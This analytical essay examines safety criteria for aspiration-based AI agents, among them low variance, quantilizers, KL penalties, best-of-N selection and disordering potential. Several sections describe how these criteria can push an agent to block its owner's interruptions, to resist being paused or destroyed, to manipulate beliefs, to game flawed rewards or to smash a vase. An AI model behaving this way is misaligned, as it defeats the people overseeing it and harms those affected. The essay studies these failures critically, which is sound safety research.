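The order of the filters can matter more than the criteria themselves. On the first day of the apple task, filtering first by the extremity of the aspiration leaves harvests of five and six apples, and the extremity of the Delta then favours five. Filtering first by the extremity of the Delta leaves −1, 0 and 1, and the extremity of the aspiration then favours harvesting one apple.

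When there are several evaluation metrics, their units can affect a safety score even before the agent combines it with other scores. To keep variance low, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring action-aspirations at a small Hausdorff distance from the state-aspiration. This is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point of the other, and if one set is a shifted copy of the other, it equals the length of the shift. Suppose the courier tracks deliveries and hours of noise. A shift of one delivery has length 1 and a shift of half an hour of noise has length 0.5, so the agent prefers the second. If the user records noise in minutes instead, the second shift has length 30 and the agent prefers the first. The user's choice of metrics was supposed to define only the task, but it also affects the safety ranking.

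Heitzig warns that even a combination of many plausible criteria may leave something out, and that an agent that strictly minimizes that combination falls into what he calls the "optimization trap". He therefore recommends keeping enough randomness in the final choice, even after filtering.

How much randomness helps depends on how badly the score is wrong. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an AI system that uses soft selection to increase a measure of the power held by the humans around it. Most of the resulting incentives looked desirable, but the system might also strategically manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. The paper leaves open whether these behaviors are faults, because they occur only where they increase total human power as the metric defines it. If they are faults,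 a smaller β would make them less frequent, but they would still score best.

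## Does aiming for low variance make an agent cautious or controlling?

Of the scores an agent could use to choose among acceptable actions, low variance is the most closely connected to the task, because the planner guarantees only the expected Total, and variance measures how far single episodes stray from it. With several metrics, the total variance is the expected squared distance between the Total and its average, which equals the sum of the individual metrics' variances.

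The courier's three policies with an expected Total of (4, 3) share an occupancy measure, but their variances differ. The total variance is 17 if the courier repeats the same action on both days, 8.5 if it draws a new action each morning, and 1 if it always pairs a day of rest with a rushed day. A variance criterion therefore favours the last policy. It also tends to discourage randomization, because randomization usually raises variance.

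### Computing the variance

Dima and colleagues compute the variance from the second moment M, the expected squared length of the future Total. M follows a recursion of its own:

M(s, a, Eₐ) = Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · [ ‖f‖² + 2 f · V(s′, Eₛ′) + the average of M(s′, a′, Eₐ′) over the agent's next choice ]

Var(s, a, Eₐ) = M(s, a, Eₐ) − ‖Q(s, a, Eₐ)‖²

Here f is the Delta of the current step, V is the expected Total of the later steps, and Q is the expected Total of the current and later steps together. The three terms in the brackets come from squaring the sum of the current Delta and the Total of the later steps.

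Suppose the courier works carefully on the first day and then tosses a coin to choose between resting and rushing. On the second day, V is (2, 2) and M is ½ · 0 + ½ · 32 = 16. The first day adds f = (2, 1), so M becomes 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. The expected Total is (4, 3), whose squared length is 25, so the variance is 33 − 25 = 8.

This score is farsighted. A myopic substitute, which takes less computation, is to prefer action-aspirations at a small Hausdorff distance from the state-aspiration. This limits the variance from mixing different actions now, but not the variance that arises later. For example, if the apple robot needs an expected four apples, both walking and public transport can have exactly four as their action-aspiration, so they score equally under the substitute. If the robot walks, it buys three apples on two days out of three and six on the third, with a variance of 2. If it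 takes public transport, it gets six apples or none, with a variance of 8.

Total variance, like the Hausdorff distance, depends on the units of the metrics, as Dima and colleagues acknowledge. Recording costs in cents instead of euros multiplies their variance by 10,000. Dividing each metric by the width of its acceptable interval would remove this effect, but that doesn't work for an exact target, because its interval has zero width.

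### Why planning for low variance is hard

The recursion evaluates a policy that the planner already has, but finding a policy with low variance is much harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

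Their proof turns an old puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, can be split into two groups with the same sum. In the corresponding environment, half of the episodes end immediately with a Total of zero. In the rest, the agent passes through one state for each number and must either gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses always cancel, as they do if the agent gains 5 and 8 and loses 3, 4 and 6. An algorithm that could always tell whether zero variance is possible would therefore solve the puzzle, in which each additional number doubles the number of possible splits. These environments are finite and acyclic, so SatisfIA's assumptions don't avoid the problem.

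Keeping variance low is difficult partly because the best next action depends on what has already happened. In another of their examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. To guarantee a Total of 1, it must remember the first result and add 1 if it received 0, or 0 if it received 1. More generally, Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early gains may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. For example, a shopping robot that receives a free pack of apples might throw some away.

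The problem becomes easier if the Deltas are whole numbers of moderate size and the state records the running Total, the sum of the Deltas so far. A linear program can then determine whether a policy exists with a given mean and at most a given variance. If each step changes the Total by at most K and the episode has T steps, the number of states grows by a factor of at most 2KT + 1. In Heitzig's apple task, the state already contains the running Total because it records the stock. With several metrics, however, the state must record a running Total for each one. Three metrics with 85 possible values each have 614,125 combinations.

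### A limit that fits into an aspiration set

An upper limit on the variance can't be added directly to the aspiration set, because the set of points it allows is not convex. Let m be the expected Total for a single metric and q the expected squared Total, so that the variance is q − m². A plan that always yields 0 has (m, q) = (0, 0), and a plan that always yields 10 has (10, 100). Both have zero variance, but a coin toss between them has (5, 50) and a variance of 25. Mixing two acceptable plans can therefore give an unacceptable one, and the planner relies on this never happening.

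The expected squared distance from a fixed number c behaves better:

E[(Total − c)²] = q − 2cm + c² = variance + (m − c)²

The middle expression is linear in m and q, so an upper limit on it is a convex constraint. With c = 10, its values for the two plans are 100 and 0, and its value for the coin toss is their average, 50. The last expression shows that a limit on this quantity also limits the variance.

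The planner can use the squared distance between the final Total and c as an evaluation metric. It starts from c² and adds f² + 2f · (W − c) at each step, where f is the amount the step adds to the Total and W is the Total before the step. The sum at the end of the episode equals the squared distance. If the state includes W, this is an ordinary metric that the algorithm for aspiration sets can handle without changes.

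Limiting the expected squared distance gives the user some assurance about single episodes, which a limit on the expected Total alone does not. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the expected squared distance is at most b, the probability of missing c by k or more is at most b/k². If a robot should bring ten apples and the limit is 1, the probability that it is off by five or more is at most 4 per cent. But if the user sets the limit at the lowest feasible value, the target lies on the boundary of the feasibility set and the agent has to minimize the expected squared distance.

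Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use the same substitution to look for policies with high mean and low variance. They guess the mean, solve the resulting standard planning problem with the running Total in the state, replace the guess with the resulting policy's mean, and repeat. They proved that this converges to a local optimum, though in their inventory example it didn't always find the best policy overall. An agent whose user has named a target number can use that number as c instead of guessing.

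### When a person is a source of variance

In the examples so far, an agent aiming for low variance has avoided unreliable buses and reckless combinations of days. But a person who might change their mind adds to the variance just as a bus that might be late does.

Suppose a robot should pick an expected ten kilograms of apples in an orchard, and the owner sometimes calls it off before it starts. Plan A leaves the radio on. The robot picks 12.5 kilograms with probability 0.8, and otherwise the owner stops it and it picks nothing. In Plan B, it switches off the radio and picks ten kilograms for certain. Both plans have a mean of 10, so the aspiration gives the robot no reason to prefer either. The variance of Plan A is

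0.8 · (12.5 − 10)² + 0.2 · (0 − 10)² = 5 + 20 = 25

and that of Plan B is zero. An agent that always takes the action with the lowest variance switches off the radio. Under the softmin rule with β = 0.1, Plan B is e²·⁵ times as likely as Plan A, or about 12 to 1, so soft selection still blocks the owner on more than nine days out of ten.

The incentive grows with the probability p that the owner interrupts. If the robot keeps its mean at ten kilograms, the variance of leaving the radio on is 100 · p/(1 − p).

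| Chance of interruption | Yield on other days | Variance | Odds in favour of blocking at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 kg | 1.01 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 12.5 kg | 25 | 12 to 1 |
| 50% | 20 kg | 100 | about 22,000 to 1 |

A robot whose owner almost never objects is nearly indifferent to whether the radio is on, while one whose owner objects half the time is almost certain to switch the radio off. The criterion therefore undermines human control most where people use that control most often.

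The myopic substitute doesn't create this incentive in the example, because both plans have an action-aspiration of exactly ten kilograms. It leaves out the owner for the same reason it leaves out the unreliable bus. The farsighted version, which Dima and colleagues call more principled, includes both.

Uncertainty about the past can create a similar incentive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The system can never be completely sure that it has reached this goal, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. If it maximizes the probability of success, it always has a reason to check once more, and perhaps to build more equipment for checking.

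An agent that only has to succeed with a probability of at least 0.95 has no reason to keep recounting its paperclips once it is 95 per cent sure of success, but it does have one if it also minimizes variance. Suppose it believes there is a 1 per cent chance that 1,000 paperclips are missing, which gives a variance of 9,900. If a recount finds and corrects nine out of ten such errors, the variance drops to about 1,000, and after another recount to about 100. The variance never reaches zero, so an agent with hard selection prefers another recount as long as one is available.

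Under a softmin rule with a fixed β, this preference fades as the possible reduction in variance shrinks. But under Heitzig's automatic rule, which always makes the best action the same number of times as likely as the worst, the preference need not fade. If recounting and stopping are the only options, their odds stay the same however little the recount achieves. (In SatisfIA's present designs the agent observes the state fully, so it can't doubt its count. The problem would arise in an extension to agents with imperfect information.)

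### What surprise-minimizing agents learned

No experiment in the aspiration literature tests whether a preference for low variance makes an agent control its surroundings. The nearest evidence comes from *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents to make their surroundings predictable. During each episode, the agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next state. The agent therefore learns to seek familiar states. It minimizes the entropy of the states it visits, a measure of how unpredictable they are, rather than the variance of a Total.

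The experiments used environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. These included a small version of Tetris, two scenarios from the shooting game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and a simulated humanoid robot on a cliff edge, on a treadmill, or on a pedestal while being pelted with boxes. The agents never received a reward for the task itself. Each learning curve averages six training runs for the games and twelve for the humanoid.

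Much of what the agents learned looks like caution. In Tetris, after 3,000 rounds of training, they played almost perfectly and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In Doom they learned to dodge fireballs, and the humanoid braced itself against the ground at the edge of the cliff. In the second Doom scenario, their estimated entropy ended up 43.1 below that of a random policy, compared with 0.3 below for an agent that sought novelty. In Tetris, theirs ended up 11.9 below and the novelty-seeking agent's 1.5 above.

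Other behaviour was closer to control. Berseth and colleagues also mention that their agents learned to shoot enemies in Doom, although they measured success by the damage the agent took. In the Atari game Assault, the agent hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting ships, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects. Shooting enemies is part of these games, so this isn't misbehaviour. But the reward doesn't distinguish hostile from harmless sources of surprise, so an agent with the same reward in a street would have a similar reason to get rid of unpredictable pedestrians.

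In Doom, the agents found a third way to avoid surprise, which was to end the game as soon as possible, because a new game returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the character invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, they let the episode continue after a loss to discourage the agent from quickly piling all its pieces into one tower. An aspiration set would rule out ending early when that makes the expected Total too low, but it wouldn't rule out shooting.

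The experiments show that seeking predictability can lead to active and fairly complex interventions, even though the reward doesn't specify any of them. But these agents maximized their reward, so the results don't show how strongly a softmin rule would produce the same behaviour. Also, none of the environments contained a person with a right to interfere.

### Variance as a measure of what people can do

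Other researchers have used variance for the opposite purpose. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted to build assistants that help people without knowing their goals. Their assistant increases the person's empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much someone's actions affect what happens:

empowerment = maximum of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

H(S) is the entropy of the future state, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the person's actions A. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose those actions. Someone has high empowerment if many outcomes are possible and their own actions determine which one occurs.

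Because this quantity is hard to compute, Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy. They simulated ten random action sequences from the current state and measured the variance of the final positions. They added this variance, with a small weight, to the reward of a software copilot in a game where the player has to land a spacecraft. The copilot could override the player's controls but didn't know where the landing site was.

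Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that lacked the extra term, in varying order. On average, they landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the term and 17 per cent without it. They also reported somewhat more control with the term, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

An agent that minimized Du and colleagues' proxy would try to leave people in situations where nothing they do makes much difference. Minimizing the variance of the Total is slightly different, because a person who has many options but always uses the same one adds nothing to this variance. The agent therefore gains nothing by removing the other options. It gains most by restricting people whose choices affect the metrics and are hard to predict.

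More variance isn't always better for people either. The copilot helped mainly by slowing the lander and keeping it stable, which made the effects of the player's actions more predictable. When Du and colleagues gave the variance term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, so many final positions remained possible but it never landed.

We can separate the two kinds of variance. If h stands for everything people choose to do, then

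Var(Total) = average of Var(Total | h) + variance of E(Total | h)

The first term is the noise that remains once people have made their choices, and the second is the influence of those choices. An agent that reduces the first term is cautious, and one that reduces the second is controlling. In the orchard, the first term is zero for both plans, and the entire variance of 25 comes from the second. A criterion that uses only the sum rewards a reduction in either term equally.

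### Can the criterion leave people out?

One remedy is to set a limit on the variance instead of minimizing it. If the limit in the orchard is 30, both plans satisfy it and the robot has no reason to switch off the radio. A limit also stops the recounting, because the agent can stop once the variance is low enough. But the user has to allow for people's behaviour when setting the limit. With a limit of 20, the robot can follow Plan A on at most 80 per cent of days and has to block the owner on the rest. A limit that is generous at first may become too strict if the owner starts to interrupt more often.

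The agent could instead count only the variance that it causes, but the result depends on what "causes" means. If it means variance from the agent's own random choices, neither orchard plan has any, and the incentive to block the owner disappears. But the robot would also no longer prefer walking to public transport, because the unreliability comes from traffic. If it means any variance that would be absent if the robot stayed at home, the unreliable bus counts again. But so does the variance from the owner's radio call, because a robot that stays at home picks no apples whether or not the owner calls. The incentive to block the owner therefore returns.

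Exempting human choices works better in these examples. The agent would use only the first term of the formula above, the noise that remains given what people do. Both orchard plans then score zero, while walking still beats public transport if the delays come from mechanical faults. However, the world model has to label human choices separately from other events, and the designer has to decide whose choices to exempt. If the exemption covers everyone, a traffic jam no longer counts as a risk, since it results from what other drivers do. If it covers only the owner, the agent may still restrict other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that increases one user's empowerment can do this, so that a bystander's actions no longer affect the outcome.

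The exemption also leaves the robot indifferent between the two plans. If it has no other criterion, the softmin rule makes them equally likely, and the robot switches off the radio on half of all days. To favour Plan A, it needs a criterion that rewards preserving the owner's ability to choose. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* provides such a metric. It takes the probability of achieving each of a person's possible goals, raises it to a power greater than 1, and adds up the results. With a power of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes scores 2, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes scores only 4 · (½)² = 1, because the metric penalizes randomness. An owner who can reliably decide whether the robot works would score 2 under Plan A and 1 under Plan B. This gives the robot a reason to leave the radio on, but the metric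 has problems of its own, including a possible incentive to manipulate people's beliefs.

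## Does choosing at random protect against a badly specified goal?

A safety score such as low variance can reward behaviour that nobody wants, and so can the evaluation metrics that define the task. Random choice might limit the damage in both cases. An agent that draws at random from all acceptable actions takes harmful ones only as often as they occur in that set, even if a mistake in the score makes one of them look best.

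Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this intuition into a guarantee for an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, there are 10,000 states, and the observed reward is wrong in at most 100 of them. If the threshold is 0.9 and at least 1,000 states reach it, the agent has at least a 90 per cent chance of picking a state whose true reward is 0.9 or more. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.81, whereas a maximizer might settle in a corrupt state with a true reward of 0.

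The guarantee weakens quickly as mistakes become more common. If the reward is wrong in a quarter of all states, the best threshold is 0.5 and the guaranteed average is only 0.25.

### At most 1/q times the harm

Everitt and colleagues adapted the quantilizer, an earlier design that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The designer supplies a base distribution D, for example the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of D, and draws an action from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

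Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does and the score leaves out, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes a. Taylor's theorem says that

Σₐ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · h(a)

The quantilizer discards part of the base distribution and multiplies the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each action is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as before, that is, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and summing over all actions proves the theorem.

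Suppose people have a thousand equally common ways of getting apples, and one of them, stripping a neighbour's orchard, does €10,000 of damage. If this plan also yields the most apples, the agents compare as follows:

| Who chooses | Chance of stripping the orchard | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.1% | €10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | €100 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | €1,000 |
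| Maximizer | 100% | €10,000 |

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best agents of this kind. If the designer knows only the average harm of the base distribution, then in the worst case all the harm comes from whichever action's probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The agent should therefore raise the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions, all by the same factor.

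### What the base distribution has to provide

The theorem compares the agent with the base distribution, so it is reassuring only if that distribution is safe. A tenfold increase in risk may be tolerable if the original risk is of negligible harm, but not if it is a one per cent chance of catastrophe. The agent must also never take an action outside the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that an action people never take could do any amount of harm without affecting the average harm they cause.

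The average unmeasured harm can also be low because large benefits offset large harms. Suppose people's shopping trips have unmeasured effects worth −€10 on average, but a trip can bring up to €5 of unmeasured benefit, such as a pleasant chat with the neighbours. The harms alone could then average almost €15. Carey's version of the theorem allows for this, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may lose up to €145 instead of €100. If the benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If the harms are limited instead, Carey proves that either imitation or maximization gives a guarantee at least as good as quantilization's.

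Difficult tasks weaken the protection too. If people would succeed only once in a million attempts, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the theorem then limits harm only to a million times the usual amount.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot should have moved forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward at the ankle. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In another, the maximizer trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring recordings of human play, and they achieved a better true result than the maximizer in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat an agent that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.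 Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from copying people rather than from how the agent selected among their actions.

### Entropy and altered rewards

Many learning algorithms encourage randomness by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy. Others subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy. Both can protect against mistakes in the reward. For a single choice with reward r(a), action probabilities p(a) and a penalty of strength τ,

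E[r] − τ · KL(p‖D) = the minimum of E[r − h]

where h ranges over all functions for which Σₐ D(a) · exp(h(a)/τ) ≤ 1. Here h(a) is the amount by which the true reward of a falls short of the stated one, and it is negative where the true reward is higher. An agent that maximizes the left-hand side is therefore preparing for the worst mistake in this set. The entropy bonus is the special case where D is uniform, and the agent's best policy then has the form of SatisfIA's softmin rule, with β = 1/τ.

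*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that, in tasks with many steps, adding an entropy term to the objective protects against a particular set of altered rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that other penalties protect against other sets.

The set allows only mistakes of up to τ · ln(1/D(a)) about an action a. This limit is 6.9τ for an action with a base probability of one in a thousand and 13.8τ for one in a million. To cover the €10,000 orchard, τ would have to be about €1,450. An agent that counts in euros would then hardly distinguish between plans, because a plan that is €10 better would be only 0.7 per cent more likely. A quantilizer's bound, by contrast, allows the harm of a single action to grow in proportion to its rarity.

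### When a few extreme outcomes carry the score

Language model training usually relies on a reward model that only approximates human judgements. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the usual KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

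Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the base policy except that it gives a small total probability g/t to outcomes with a reward above t. This raises the average reward by about g or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(g/t) · ln( (g/t) / P(reward > t) )

When g = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00016 if the base policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t², and it shrinks towards zero as t grows. If that probability is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays near 10. When the reward has heavy tails, the agent can therefore reach an arbitrarily high reward while remaining almost identical to the base policy. The true utility hardly improves if it has light tails.

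Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the expected utility without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit. The result depends on the independence assumption, which they think real reward models violate.

They then replaced the penalty with a threshold, so that the agent accepts every outcome with reward at least t. They note that this could represent a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true utility, raising t eventually brings the expected utility back to that of the base policy, because nearly all outcomes above the threshold are there because of error. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the errors dominate the whole acceptable set. A moderate target avoids this limiting case, but because of the ceiling rather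 than the random choice.

The proof also matters for aspiration sets because Dima and colleagues propose the KL divergence from a default policy as a safety criterion. Suppose the default shopper brings home ten apples on half of all days and none on the rest, and the user wants an expected Total of ten. Bringing ten apples every day has a divergence of 0.69 from the default. The agent could instead behave as usual on 999 days out of 1,000 and fetch 5,005 apples by lorry on the remaining day. If the default shopper uses the lorry once in a million days, the divergence is about 0.006, so the criterion strongly favours occasionally using the lorry over bringing ten apples every day.

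A limit on variance would exclude this plan, and so would a quantilizer's limit. A limit on KL divergence allows the plan to make the lorry a thousand times as likely, because KL divergence averages the changes in probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make the lorry at most ten times as likely.

Tests on two open-source reward models gave no clear sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random texts with each model, and used one of them to score another 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. These results suggest that the worst case was not a practical problem for these two models, but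 the tests measured rewards rather than errors, and future reward models may behave differently.

### Sampling from language models

Selection can also take place after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if the language model has written it, so the probability of picking it is at most N times the probability that the language model writes it in a single attempt. By Taylor's argument, the expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the language model alone. The forum comment *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends sampling from a base model, before any reinforcement learning, as a practical way to approximate a quantilizer. Training a quantilizer directly is still an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

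Experiments confirm that stronger selection can make results worse. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which results got worse once N exceeded 16. The preference labels in that study had 25 per cent noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the true reward eventually falls as N grows. Soft selection among the N answers prevented most of this decline, but only with the right amount of randomness, and finding that amount requires some knowledge of the true reward.

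There may be no right amount of randomness if a designer cares about several results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. With 75 candidates for each choice, the better settings raised the rate of safe completion by eight to nine percentage points from the unsteered model's 43.8 per cent. Very soft selection lost most of this gain. No single β was best for both safe completion and rule violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the protection modest.

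Other proposals rely less on randomness. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds a separate limit on how far selection can depart from the original model, so that performance no longer falls as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the reward estimates more pessimistic without changing the distribution.

### Small risks add up

A guarantee for one choice can become worthless over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps is

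1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the agent would have to keep the risk per step to about 0.001 per cent. Choosing the whole plan at random, instead of one action at a time, makes no difference if every sequence of actions is equally likely, because 63 per cent of those sequences contain a harmful action.

Quantilizers have an additional problem when harm results from a combination of steps. Suppose human traders place an aggressive order on one day in ten, independently of other days, and the market crashes only after ten aggressive days in a row. Under the base distribution, the probability that ten given days are all aggressive is one in ten billion. If aggressive orders have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 places one every day and is certain to cause the crash. It makes an aggressive order only ten times as likely on each day, but over ten days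 these factors multiply to ten billion.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps by treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward. The best policy needs no memory, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. The extension assumes that harms are independent in a certain sense, so it doesn't remove the danger from harms that depend on a whole sequence of steps, such as the crash.

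A limit on the probability of whole sequences does cover such harms. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that language models reproduce copyrighted text, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the predictions of a safer model. It sets a fixed budget for the sum of the logarithms of the probability ratios over the whole text, and later tokens can use whatever earlier ones leave unused. If no text of 1,000 tokens may become more than ten times as likely as under the safer model, each token can on average become only 0.23 per cent more likely. An agent limited in this way can depart only very slightly from the safer model if it does so at every step, but it can make a few larger departures where they matter most.

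### What counts as "at random"?

When an agent gives its options equal probabilities, the result depends on how the options are listed. If the apple robot chooses among walking, public transport and staying at home, it uses public transport a third of the time, but this rises to ten times out of twelve if the programmer lists ten bus lines separately. The softmin rule has the same weakness, since ten copies of an action are together ten times as likely as one.

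Continuous choices also have no neutral list of options. Suppose a delivery robot may cover ten kilometres at any speed from 5 to 20 km/h. If it draws the speed uniformly, it travels faster than 15 km/h on a third of its trips. If it instead draws the travel time uniformly, from half an hour to two hours, it exceeds that speed on only a ninth of them.

A base distribution taken from human behaviour avoids this problem, because the probability that people take a bus doesn't depend on how a programmer groups the bus lines. But this approach requires data on how people do the task, which may not exist for a new task.

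Harmful plans can also be common among the acceptable ones under any reasonable list of plans. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, but just 12 plans meet the target and 8 of these are harmful. A random acceptable plan is then harmful two times out of three. This is likely whenever drastic measures are the main way to reach a target, as they may be for restoring the pre-industrial climate. The courier with an expected Total of exactly (4, 3) is an extreme case, because every acceptable policy involves the same average amount of rushing.

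### The price in variance and predictability

Randomization conflicts somewhat with keeping variance low. If all the policies in a random draw have the same expected Total, the overall variance is the average of the policies' variances. The courier's three policies for (4, 3) have variances of 17, 8.5 and 1, so drawing one of them with equal probabilities gives a variance of about 8.8, far more than that of the steadiest policy but about half that of the most erratic one. If the policies have different expected Totals, those differences add further variance.

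People also find it harder to supervise an agent that acts at random. A driver can learn to expect a delivery robot that always takes the same route, but if the robot chooses a new route every day, an unusual one might be a malfunction or just chance. Random behaviour also makes testing harder. An agent that misbehaves in one in 1,000 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 test episodes without a fault, and testers would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

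The agent could reduce this conflict by drawing its policy before the episode begins and showing it to the people concerned. The draw would still protect against a mistake in the score, because it doesn't favour the action that the mistake makes attractive. But people would need to understand the policy and have time to object.

### Random draws or explicit criteria?

Many members of the SatisfIA team value randomization for its own sake, but Heitzig is more sceptical of relying on it. He doubts that harmful ways of meeting a goal are always rare enough for a uniform draw to be safe, and he thinks drawing from all policies that meet the goal may be computationally intractable unless the agent can do it step by step. He would therefore have the agent select mainly by explicit safety criteria.

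The two positions meet in his rule of a fixed ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. If this ratio is ten, no action can be more than ten times as likely as under a uniform draw. By Taylor's argument, a completely mistaken safety criterion can then multiply the expected harm of a single draw by at most ten, compared with choosing uniformly. (The step that mixes candidates to meet the aspiration can change these probabilities.)

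The same ratio also limits how much a correct criterion can help, since every action keeps at least a tenth of its probability under a uniform draw. If a uniform draw is harmful 0.1 per cent of the time, a correct criterion can lower this rate to 0.01 per cent at best, which still leaves an almost 10 per cent chance of harm over 1,000 independent steps. A mistaken criterion can raise the rate to 1 per cent, which makes harm almost certain over the same period. For long tasks, the agent would have to exclude the actions it recognizes as dangerous, not just make them less likely. Randomness could then protect only against the dangers the agent fails to recognize.

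## Do criteria for low disruption and short plans prevent harmful side effects?

An agent can only exclude dangerous actions if its calculations identify them as dangerous. The evaluation metrics often don't, because a user who asks a robot for apples rarely lists every vase it might knock over on the way. Researchers call such unlisted damage a side effect. The SatisfIA team hopes to catch side effects with generic criteria that don't require a list of things to protect. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* compares these criteria very roughly to guidelines such as caution, modesty and patience.

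Three of the team's scores measure disruption. Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world, default-policy divergence measures how unusual its behaviour is, and terminal-state distance measures how much the world has changed by the end of the episode.

### How much disorder could the agent cause?

The disordering potential of a state is the highest Shannon entropy of future courses of events that any policy could produce from that state. The entropy is zero if only one course of events is possible, and ln n if n courses are equally likely. Dima and colleagues want the agent to avoid states from which it could disorder its surroundings, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. For example, a robot that can carry a parcel either through a glass shop or along an empty corridor should take the corridor.

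The planner computes the score backwards from the end of the episode, where it is zero. If the planner already knows H(s′) for every state that might come next, the potential after action a is

H(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · [ −log T(s, a)(s′) + H(s′) ]

The first term in the brackets is the unpredictability of the next state, and the second is the disorder still possible after it. In state s, the disordering policy chooses the action probabilities p(a) that maximize

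Σₐ p(a) · [ H(s, a) − log p(a) ]

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each p(a) has to equal the same constant at the maximum. This gives H(s, a) − log p(a) − 1 = λ, so p(a) is proportional to exp(H(s, a)). Inserting these probabilities into the sum yields the recursion

H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a))

The agent never follows the disordering policy. It only uses H(s, a) as a loss when it chooses among its acceptable actions.

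### A vase that scores better broken

A simple example shows a serious problem with this score. Dima and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it uses only their definition and recursion.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a vase for T steps. In each step it can smash the vase or leave it alone, and nothing else can change. There are T + 1 possible courses of events, because the vase can break in any of the T steps or survive. The disordering policy would make them all equally likely, so the intact vase has a disordering potential of log(T + 1). Once the vase is broken, only one course of events remains and the potential is zero. Because a low potential counts as safe, smashing the vase immediately gets the best score.

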